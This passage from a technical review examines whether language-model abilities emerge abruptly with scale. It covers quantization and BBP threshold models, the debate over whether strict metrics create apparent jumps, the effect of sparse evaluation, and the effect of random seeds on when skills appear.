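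They tested this on an artificial data set of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for a typical subtask.

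The evidence from language models is less clear-cut. In the Pythia family, a set of models trained on the same text, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss fell as N^(−0.083) across the six smaller models they measured. With such a small exponent, a model that already had 1,000 quanta would cut its excess loss by less than 0.01% by learning one more. The loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many.

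Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a polygenic token is hard to tell from one that improves gradually, and that it could be simpler to treat the whole process as smooth. They trained only one model at each size, so some of the sharp drops may be due to chance. They also tried to identify quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens with similar gradients. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the model predicts −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is a weak test.

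*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to derive a joint law for model size and the amount of unique text, arguing that repeating text adds no new rare skills.

The quantization model and BBP also predict different data requirements for rare skills. The quantization model assumes that a skill needs a certain number of relevant examples, so a skill ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. This makes sense if the learner can identify the relevant examples, as the networks in the subtask experiment could from a label in the input. Otherwise, the irrelevant examples act as noise. The spike strength is then proportional to the skill's frequency, and by the BBP formula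 a skill ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. A plus sign marks many of the additions in ordinary text, so the quantization model's estimate may be more accurate for arithmetic.

### When there are too many spikes

So far we have assumed that each feature adds its own outlier to an otherwise unchanged bulk. This holds if there are far fewer features than dimensions. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) studies the case where the number of directions carrying a signal grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

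The signal's eigenvalues then form a continuous band instead of isolated outliers. This band is merged with the noise band when the signal is weak and separates from it above a critical signal strength. The noise band also changes shape, so the Marchenko–Pastur law no longer gives its edges. Forner and colleagues derived the spectrum with the non-rigorous replica method, and their simulations matched the derived spectrum.

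If the signal directions all have the same strength and make up a small fraction r of the total, the critical strength is higher than √c by about

3 c^(2/3) r^(1/3).

This formula is a fit to numerical solutions. Because of the cube root, even a small r makes a difference. If one direction in a thousand carries a signal, spikes of strength 0.5 need about 6 samples per dimension to separate from the noise, compared with 4 for a single spike. The formula gives only the point where a gap opens in the spectrum. Forner and colleagues don't calculate overlaps, so the eigenvectors may already contain some information about the signal before the gap opens.

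This undermines the independence between spikes that Baik and Silverstein proved for a fixed number of them. With very many spikes, the threshold for one skill depends on the number of other skills as well as its own strength.

Forner and colleagues also solve a case in which every direction carries some signal and the strengths follow a continuous power law. The spectrum is then a smooth density with no separate outliers to count. Similarly, in the quadratic networks of Defilippis and colleagues (2025), the outliers merge into a long tail when there are enough data to learn nearly all the features, while the error continues to fall as a power law. Language models also have reshaped spectra rather than a few clear outliers, so even if individual thresholds exist, they may be impossible to read from the eigenvalues.

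### What a smooth loss can hide

A model could learn individual features abruptly while its loss falls smoothly, but the smooth curve isn't evidence that it does. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) explains similar power laws without any thresholds. It attributes the fall in loss over training to softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and adds separate laws for width and depth. The losses of the Pythia models also fit these laws. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses another explanation, that features sharing too few dimensions interfere, and that this interference shrinks as the network gets wider. It warns that matching an exponent is only a reason to test a mechanism further.

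Better evidence comes from decomposing the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped answer digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups reflected each digit's position but not whether the sum involved a carry. No group contained more than about 51% carries. They then split each change in loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the weights, and grouping by these contributions produced a group with 97% carries. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave groups that matched particular grammatical constructions.

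Many of these hidden changes happened after the ordinary loss curve had flattened out. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the point where a curve bends most, and every curve has such a point, even a smooth one. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that skills develop at different times than that each one arrives suddenly.

A task score jumps visibly only if the task depends on one feature, or on a few with similar thresholds. In the worked example, a task that used features 90 to 110 would improve between about 8,100 and 12,100 samples per dimension, if we ignore the gradual rise of each overlap after its threshold. This would look fairly abrupt on a logarithmic plot. A task that drew equally on the first 100 features would improve over a ten-thousandfold range of samples per dimension. If a task needs all of its features at once, its score can also stay low until the network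 learns the weakest feature.

We can't tell from the theory which real tasks are of which kind. In the mathematical models, researchers choose the features and their strengths, but nobody has a list of these for addition or Word in Context. The experiment on addition suggests that even this simple skill has several parts.

We can at least observe the order in which skills appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a given accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and they usually learned combined tasks after their component tasks. This regularity fits a shared ranking of feature strengths, but it would also appear if every skill improved gradually and some were harder than others.

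## How much of a reported jump comes from the choice of metric?

A skill that improves gradually can still produce a jump in the score if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. Researchers still debate their claim. Some jumps do disappear under a metric that gives partial credit, but researchers have since found others that don't.

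### How a strict score delays success

If a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. With one token per digit, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets a five-digit answer right about 3% of the time. That rises to 59% at 90% per digit and 95% at 99%. An exact-match test fails an answer for a single wrong token, so the score on this task barely rises while p climbs to 50%. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation because real errors aren't independent.

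"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" proposes token edit distance as an alternative metric. It counts the token changes, insertions and deletions needed to correct an answer. For an answer of L tokens with per-token accuracy p, this is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the per-token error rate. For the five-digit answer, it falls from 2.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.5 at p = 0.9.

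Multiple-choice tests hide progress in another way, because they count an answer as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That probability can rise for a long time before the mark changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form of the argument, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and the test records only whether the score has passed a fixed cutoff.

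Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of model size and that p = exp(−loss). Accuracy, p^L, is then exp(−L × loss), so doubling the length of the answer has the same effect as doubling the loss. On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the whole accuracy curve to the right without making it steeper. Accuracy on long answers looks more like a jump because more of the curve's flat part falls within the range of model sizes that developers have trained.

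### Three tests of the idea

The first test used the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in 2023, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the same outputs improved steadily when scored by edit distance. With more test questions, the researchers found that every model beat chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

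Berti and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that the plot with extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. That is true, but the plot still shows that the small models scored above zero. I think the gap between the models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters is a bigger problem, because it could hide a sudden change.

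In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They looked for possible jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical difference between scores at neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible jumps. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had marked by hand.

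These counts depend on the threshold for calling a change a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, the survey required a ratio above 100, whereas four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5. We also need to compare the 92% with how often each metric was used, because the most common metrics will have the most jumps of any kind.

In the same survey, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on tasks where multiple-choice grades had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

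For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply at a particular network size. Networks that classified handwritten characters also appeared to gain an ability suddenly when they scored a point only for getting several characters in a row right.

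The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show that metrics created the jumps reported in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models may have real emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Others have adopted their advice to use continuous metrics, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several forecasting methods based on such metrics.

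### Tasks that stay at chance until a critical loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied by plotting task scores against pretraining loss, the model's loss on its training text, instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks at regular intervals during training. Models of different sizes scored nearly the same when they had the same loss.

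Scores improved from the start on eight of the tasks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Those four were two exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, plus GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and its Chinese translation. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a guessing model's score is only about 0.4 percentage points, and the flat stretch can't be put down to a short test.

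These four tasks also weren't marked more strictly than the rest. TriviaQA's quiz questions require an exact match, as GSM8K does, and RACE is a multiple-choice reading test in much the same format as MMLU. Yet scores on TriviaQA and RACE improved from the start, while scores on GSM8K and MMLU were flat at first. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. On a four-option exam, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75 without knowing any more about the questions.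 Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something, and the models scored that low only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspect that the Brier scores in the LaMDA plots had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model scored better than it would have by giving every option equal probability, and the smooth curve is compatible with an ability that appears only at the largest size.

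No continuous metric was reported for the maths problems, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong, so strict marking could still explain the flat stretch there. The evidence against the metric being the only cause therefore comes mostly from the two exams.

A score that stays at chance and then climbs gradually has the shape of a continuous transition, such as BBP. More training data could also bring a model to the threshold without any increase in size. In a separate experiment with 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters, none trained on more than 500 billion tokens, scores on the four tasks stayed close to chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the main experiment, which was trained on more text, passed the threshold. The BBP comparison predicts this, but so would any account in which the loss measures overall progress.

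The results don't explain why the turning point is at 2.2, and that number would change with a different training corpus or tokenizer. The loss also doesn't fully determine the scores. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on other languages, with or without English mixed in. In Basque, the two versions became almost equally good at predicting text, but only the one trained with English improved sharply on the test questions.

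### Jumps in continuous measures

In 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* still presented the two papers as rival answers. They disagree partly because a metric can be continuous and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model learns what a plausible answer looks like, and the probability it gives each of four options rises from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct option falls from 4.6 to 3.0, but the model still can't tell which option is correct. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) came to accept a version of this point in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They found that the link between compute and performance weakens when the score compares the right option with the wrong ones, and that the Brier score doesn't restore it.

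A task with a one-token answer is a cleaner test, because L = 1 and errors can't compound across tokens. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* to test Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints.

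Probability isn't a perfectly neutral measure either, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand halves the loss but still looks flat on a plot of the probability. Two other results suggest that the models did change internally. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, from just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. They also trained a small network on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the loss on individual outputs fell in sharp steps.

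These models are small, and each task in the main experiments was a single prompt. The models start to succeed on different prompts at slightly different points, so an average over many prompts would rise less abruptly.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) runs a broader test on grammar, comparing the log-probabilities of a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. This avoids the problem of the wrong options, because the difference grows only if the model learns to tell the two sentences apart. For most grammatical rules, the difference and the accuracy grew during the same part of training, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The result confirms when the improvement happened but is weaker evidence of how abrupt it was.

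All of this happened within single training runs, whereas the classic plots compare models of different sizes. The best evidence for that comparison is an experiment by Gu and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues. Gu's team trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Whether a model learned the biographies changed sharply with its size and with their share of the mixture. Both transitions were visible in the loss on held-out text, which the p^L argument assumes to be smooth.

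Some other findings are harder to connect with skills. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds that several continuous statistics, including word length and changes in vocabulary, reach a turning point at about the same stage of training. It argues that a metric artefact can't explain several simultaneous turning points. But one change in the model's language could move all of these statistics, and none of them measures success at a task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt swings in behaviour during training, in both directions. The swings remain when the score is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period, so general testing noise isn't the cause.

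*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a large survey of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. In one controlled experiment it describes, the combined effect of many attention heads on the model's behaviour changed sharply even though the heads themselves changed gradually.

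### When all-or-nothing is the right score

A jump that disappears under a metric with partial credit may still matter to the people using the model. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* makes this case in reply to the mirage argument. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and wouldn't help them.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares sudden capability gains to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumping height improves steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, consist of a series of such hurdles, and one mistake can ruin the rest. When per-step accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, success on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 82%.

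The blog also notes that we often can't break a task into steps until somebody has solved it, so there may be no partial-credit score to track before then. Such a jump can still surprise people who rely on the model, even though none of the individual skills involved has changed suddenly.

### A threshold behind a strict score

A task can have a real threshold and a misleading metric at the same time. In the earlier example, PCA starts to detect a hidden direction with a spike strength of 0.5 at 4 samples per dimension. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and the probability of getting each one right equals the squared overlap R². This link between R² and success is a simplifying assumption, and a real task might follow some other function.

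| Samples per dimension | One step right (R²) | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.985 | 0.86 |

At twice the threshold, the model gets 40% of the steps right but would most likely solve none of 1,000 ten-step problems. Its score on these problems reaches 1% at about 14 samples per dimension and 50% at about 88, which is 22 times the real threshold. By then the overlap is close to its maximum and changing slowly, so a search for the cause of the jump around that point would miss it.

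Strict scoring also removes the kink at the threshold. R² starts to rise there with a nonzero slope, but its tenth power, the ten-step score, starts out so flat that the curve has no visible corner. The rise is more gradual too. R² goes from 10% to 90% over a 12-fold increase in data, while the ten-step score takes a 21-fold increase.

A smooth metric can also hide the threshold. The loss on the whole answer, which is minus the logarithm of the ten-step score, is 4.1 at 16 samples per dimension, 1.5 at 40 and 0.15 at 400. These values nearly follow a power law with an exponent of 1. If we had only models in this range, we would find a scaling law and might conclude that there was no threshold.

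We would need a partial-credit score and models on both sides of 4 samples per dimension to find the threshold. The average number of correct steps is zero up to that point and starts to rise immediately after. In this example, partial credit makes the rise begin earlier but leaves a flat stretch below the threshold. If the metric were the only cause of the jump, partial credit would remove the flat stretch.

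By this test, the exam results that Du and colleagues report seem to show a threshold, though not necessarily a BBP one. The GPT-3 arithmetic results look like an effect of the metric, since even the smallest model beat chance. But there could still be a threshold below 350 million parameters, where Schaeffer and colleagues had no models to test.

### What the metric leaves unexplained

The p^L formula doesn't explain why p improves at one model size rather than another. That leaves a lot unexplained for arithmetic. Under the formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% only if the loss on the answer falls 22-fold, whatever the answer's length. If that loss fell as N^(−0.083), the rate Michaud and colleagues measured on ordinary text, this would take about 10¹⁶ times as many parameters.

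GPT-3 needed far less. If we convert the three-digit addition scores quoted earlier to losses with the same formula, the exponent is about 0.8 between 6 billion and 13 billion parameters and 0.9 between 13 billion and 175 billion. These are similar enough for progress to have been smooth, as Schaeffer and colleagues maintain. But they are about ten times the exponent for ordinary text. That difference doesn't depend on the choice between exact match and edit distance, so it must come from the models, their data or the task.

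The choice of metric also can't explain jumps on tasks where performance changes abruptly under every measure tried so far. Wei's best example is a BIG-Bench task in which the model rewrites text in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The slope of the loss on the correct answer changes sharply at the model size where the score starts to rise quickly.

French-to-English translation is a weaker case, although Berti and colleagues cite it as a jump under a continuous metric. The metric is BLEU, which gives credit for words and phrases that match a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU multiplies the match rates for phrases of one to four words, so an output with no matching four-word phrase scores zero. A metric that gives partial credit can therefore still change abruptly. The phonetic task doesn't have this problem, because its kink is in the loss itself. But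 with only a handful of models on the curve, one lucky or unlucky training run could also produce a kink.

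## How much comes from random seeds, few models and small tests?

Even with a fair metric, a short test or a plot with few models can make gradual progress look sudden. Experiments with many random seeds, however, show that a single training run can gain a skill abruptly, and that the seed partly determines the model size and training step at which this happens.

### Scores of zero

A model that gets 1% of questions right will score zero on a 50-question test about 60% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 6% still has about a 5% chance of scoring zero. Scores that stay at zero can therefore hide real progress, especially when strict marking keeps early accuracies low.

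Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with this by adding questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the same questions and asked each one many more times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are right, usually with a limit of about 100,000 attempts, then estimates the success rate by dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts. Stopping so early makes the estimate rough and, on average, too high. When the true rate is low, stopping at the second success gives an average estimate of about twice that rate. All the weak models share this error, so it has little effect on the trend.

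They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. The small models succeeded around 1 time in 100,000, and success rates rose steadily with model size. One task was Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a string of emojis. Other researchers had listed it as an example of a sudden jump in ability. The 2.4-billion-parameter model still succeeded only 0.26% of the time, so one attempt at each of 100 such questions would usually have scored zero.

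Hu and colleagues then predicted the largest model's scores from the smaller models, using the same exponential formula that Schaeffer and colleagues derived for exact-match accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% for the first series and measured 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. Their other three predictions were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, so the smallest error was probably partly luck. All four predictions were still far better than anything we could extrapolate from scores that are all zero.

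The formula failed on another group of eight tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, the success rate rose faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step in a chain of reasoning followed the formula, progress on the whole chain would slow down relative to the formula, so multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that a model contains several ways of solving a task and that one which scales better takes over. A curve combining two such methods fit better, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers, and each task had only 20 questions.

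Guessing succeeds too often on multiple-choice tests for PassUntil to work, so it can't show whether models improve along the flat stretch on MMLU. A tiny but nonzero success rate doesn't rule out a threshold, because a finite system below the BBP threshold would still have some overlap with the hidden direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/10,000 with it. The steady rise in success rate over an 80-fold range of model sizes is stronger evidence against a threshold on the tasks tested with PassUntil.

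### Gaps between model sizes

The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested leave a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two. Suppose that accuracy on some task follows their smooth formula and reaches 90% at 175 billion parameters. If the loss on the answer falls with an exponent of 0.9, roughly the rate estimated earlier for GPT-3's addition, the scores are:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Among the four models? |
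|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0% | Yes |
| 1.3 billion | 0.02% | Yes |
| 6.7 billion | 14% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 34% | No |
| 30 billion | 60% | No |
| 70 billion | 79% | No |
| 175 billion | 90% | Yes |

A plot of only the four available models would show two scores of zero, a small rise and then a jump. Adding the three missing models would replace the jump with a gradual rise.

The logarithmic axis makes the start look more sudden. The last gap fills about half the width of the plot, and the curve is almost flat over most of the other half. On a linear axis, the first three models would fall in the leftmost 4%, and the climb from 14% to 90% would look like a long ramp.

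### Noise in ordinary benchmark scores

Scores also vary when nothing important about the model has changed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 saved checkpoints of training. The researchers also retrained a model of this size with different starting weights and data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run, so developers can estimate the noise without retraining the model many times.

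This noise limits how well a curve fitted to small models can predict a larger model's score. When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks, the errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks, and noise statistically accounted for about 43% of the differences in error.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of the Pythia models, which with the originals gave ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the way the text was divided into batches. Average accuracy was similar across the seeds of each size, apart from two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked during training. But models of the same size often disagreed about individual questions, with agreement of only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (chance)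 to 1 (perfect), so similar averages can hide large differences in particular skills.

Larger models can be less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on some benchmarks varied greatly, even when every run used the same data in the same order. Other measures were fairly steady, including HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending to a passage.

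Noise of one or two percentage points can blur the start of a rise or produce a small kink. It can't explain a rise from near zero to 80%, as on GPT-3's three-digit addition. Random seeds could explain a rise that large only if runs of the same size ended with completely different abilities.

### Two groups of runs at the same size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that random seeds contribute to sudden capability gains on some tasks. They trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, using 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. In the addition task, the digits were in reverse order, with hints marking their positions. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, the models counted from one number to another, with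 sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

At many model sizes, the addition scores formed two separate groups, with some runs nearly always failing on the longer numbers and others often succeeding. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. But the most common score jumped once successful runs outnumbered failed ones.

This can make a plot misleading. Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%, and that the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score then rises by 17 points at each step up in size. But a researcher who trains one model per size will see only scores of 5% and 90%. There is a 57% chance that the plot shows one clean jump and a 41% chance that the score falls at least once. If two researchers each see a clean jump, there is only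 a 29% chance that the jumps fall between the same two sizes.

Zhao and colleagues plotted individual seed numbers across model sizes and found both jumps and nearly straight lines. They chose the most extreme cases, so these plots show what can happen rather than what usually does. The same seed number also produces unrelated starting weights in a larger network, so each curve is effectively a series of separate draws, as in the example.

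Averages can also be misleading. On the counting task, the average score first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Among runs that scored above 50%, the average rose throughout. The initial drop occurred because fewer runs succeeded.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so strict marking alone does not explain them. But this measure depends only on the worst token, which makes it similar to exact match. Their experiment with larger language models is a better check because it used the ordinary loss on the answer.

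For that experiment, they took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or higher. At 10%, the distribution of the loss on the answers across runs also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while that of the general training loss had one smooth peak.

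This result reflects knowledge less than the name MMLU suggests, because the two groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers. The runs were also less independent than 80 models trained from scratch, because replacing only the last layers left most of the pretrained network in place. A version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded consistently on the 10% mixture, but size may not be the only reason, since it made five passes through the data and the smaller version made two.

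Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. Two rules fitted the training questions: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. For "The cat that can swim is hungry", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on such sentences. With six layers, the models applied one rule more consistently. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

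### Sudden gains at random times

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same randomness within training, using the ten seeds of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They gave each model a prompt and counted a skill as present if the model ranked the correct next token as most likely. They searched the saved checkpoints for the first one that met this test.

One prompt required the model to copy a string of numbers. All ten seeds learned this by the end of training at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The training step at which models learned it varied widely between seeds, although larger models learned it earlier on average. Results were similar on three other tasks: repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something in a sentence. Many models about the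 size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) never learned the last task.

The gains were sudden compared with the full length of training, because the checkpoints on either side of a leap were usually 1,000 steps apart, or about 0.7% of the run. But the models trained on about 2 billion tokens between those checkpoints, so the change could look gradual with more frequent checkpoints.

When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns into the checkpoint before the leap, as described earlier, the skill appeared there, and the effect was larger when they replaced more heads. They didn't change each head's values, which determine what information it takes from the tokens it attends to. So that checkpoint already had most of what it needed to use the right tokens, but didn't yet attend to them.

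The transplant went back only one checkpoint, so the other parts of the model may not have been ready much earlier. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to judge the result. They found that different examples of copying depend on some of the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 most important heads for different prompts overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

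In two artificial tasks, the correct attention pattern was known in advance. The first was the earlier task, where each output bit recorded whether an odd or even number of 3 relevant input bits, out of 16, were ones. Networks trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. With 8 relevant bits instead of 3, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000.

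The second task was to predict how a row of coloured cells would change. Each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells, and the networks had to infer the rule from earlier rows. Longer rows made the initial flat stretch longer, although the rules were no more complicated. With rows of 512 cells, the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps. The same kind of push towards the correct cells shortened the flat stretch to about 100 steps for every row length.

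More attention heads helped on both tasks, as long as each head was large enough. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find a useful pattern. The same reasoning applies to neurons in a wide network, where only one has to start in a good position. This would explain why larger models learn earlier on average while individual runs still depend on luck.

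Sometimes the timing barely varies between seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict what followed it. In each of six training set-ups, these heads formed at nearly the same point for all three seeds, and a formula based on batch size and context length predicted that point well. The timing varied more in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), where the standard deviation of the waiting time before learning was between 22% and 71% of the average. Those figures also come from three seeds per setting, and they leave out settings where any seed failed to learn within 50,000 steps.

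Some of the variation may be predictable from measurements inside the model. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) measured how strongly attention heads focused on the previous token before a later skill appeared. In six models not used to fit the method, these measurements predicted when the skill would appear with a median error of 5%.

### Which theory matches the variation?

In ordinary BBP, finite-size rounding makes runs differ only in a narrow range around the threshold. In the earlier example with a spike of 0.5 and a million samples, the limiting overlap is only 0.18 at the upper end of this range. Most runs in the range would therefore have a low overlap, and runs well above it would all have nearly the same overlap. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found both near-total failures and strong successes at each of several model sizes.

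Online learning matches the Pythia results better, because in its random critical window some runs have escaped the initial search while others are still in it. But online PCA doesn't separate the runs into two distinct groups. Under Dey's formula, the distribution of the overlap at the threshold has a single broad peak and a long tail towards zero.

The division is much clearer when the information exponent k is higher, because the search then takes far longer than the final rise. The table compares runs that start from random directions in 10,000 dimensions, with training stopped when half the runs have reached an overlap of 1. Its values are calculated from the growth rates of Ben Arous and colleagues, ignoring noise and the slowdown near full overlap.

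| Information exponent | Runs with an overlap between 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 3 or 4, almost every run has either finished or barely begun. The odd-or-even task of Baherwani and colleagues has a similar obstacle, since knowing one or two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the output. They also briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on text. This warm-up tended to make the models learn word repetition earlier, much as a warm start shortens the search in the theory, but it didn't consistently help with numbered lists. The evidence is weak because they used only four seeds.

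Neither theory describes the question-forming models well, because both assume that an unsuccessful learner has failed to find the signal. The models that scored 0% had learned a different rule that fitted their training questions just as well, so more training on the same data might never correct them. The addition and counting models also had to handle lengths beyond those in their training data. A model that is only slow to learn should eventually catch up, so training the failed runs for longer would help to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

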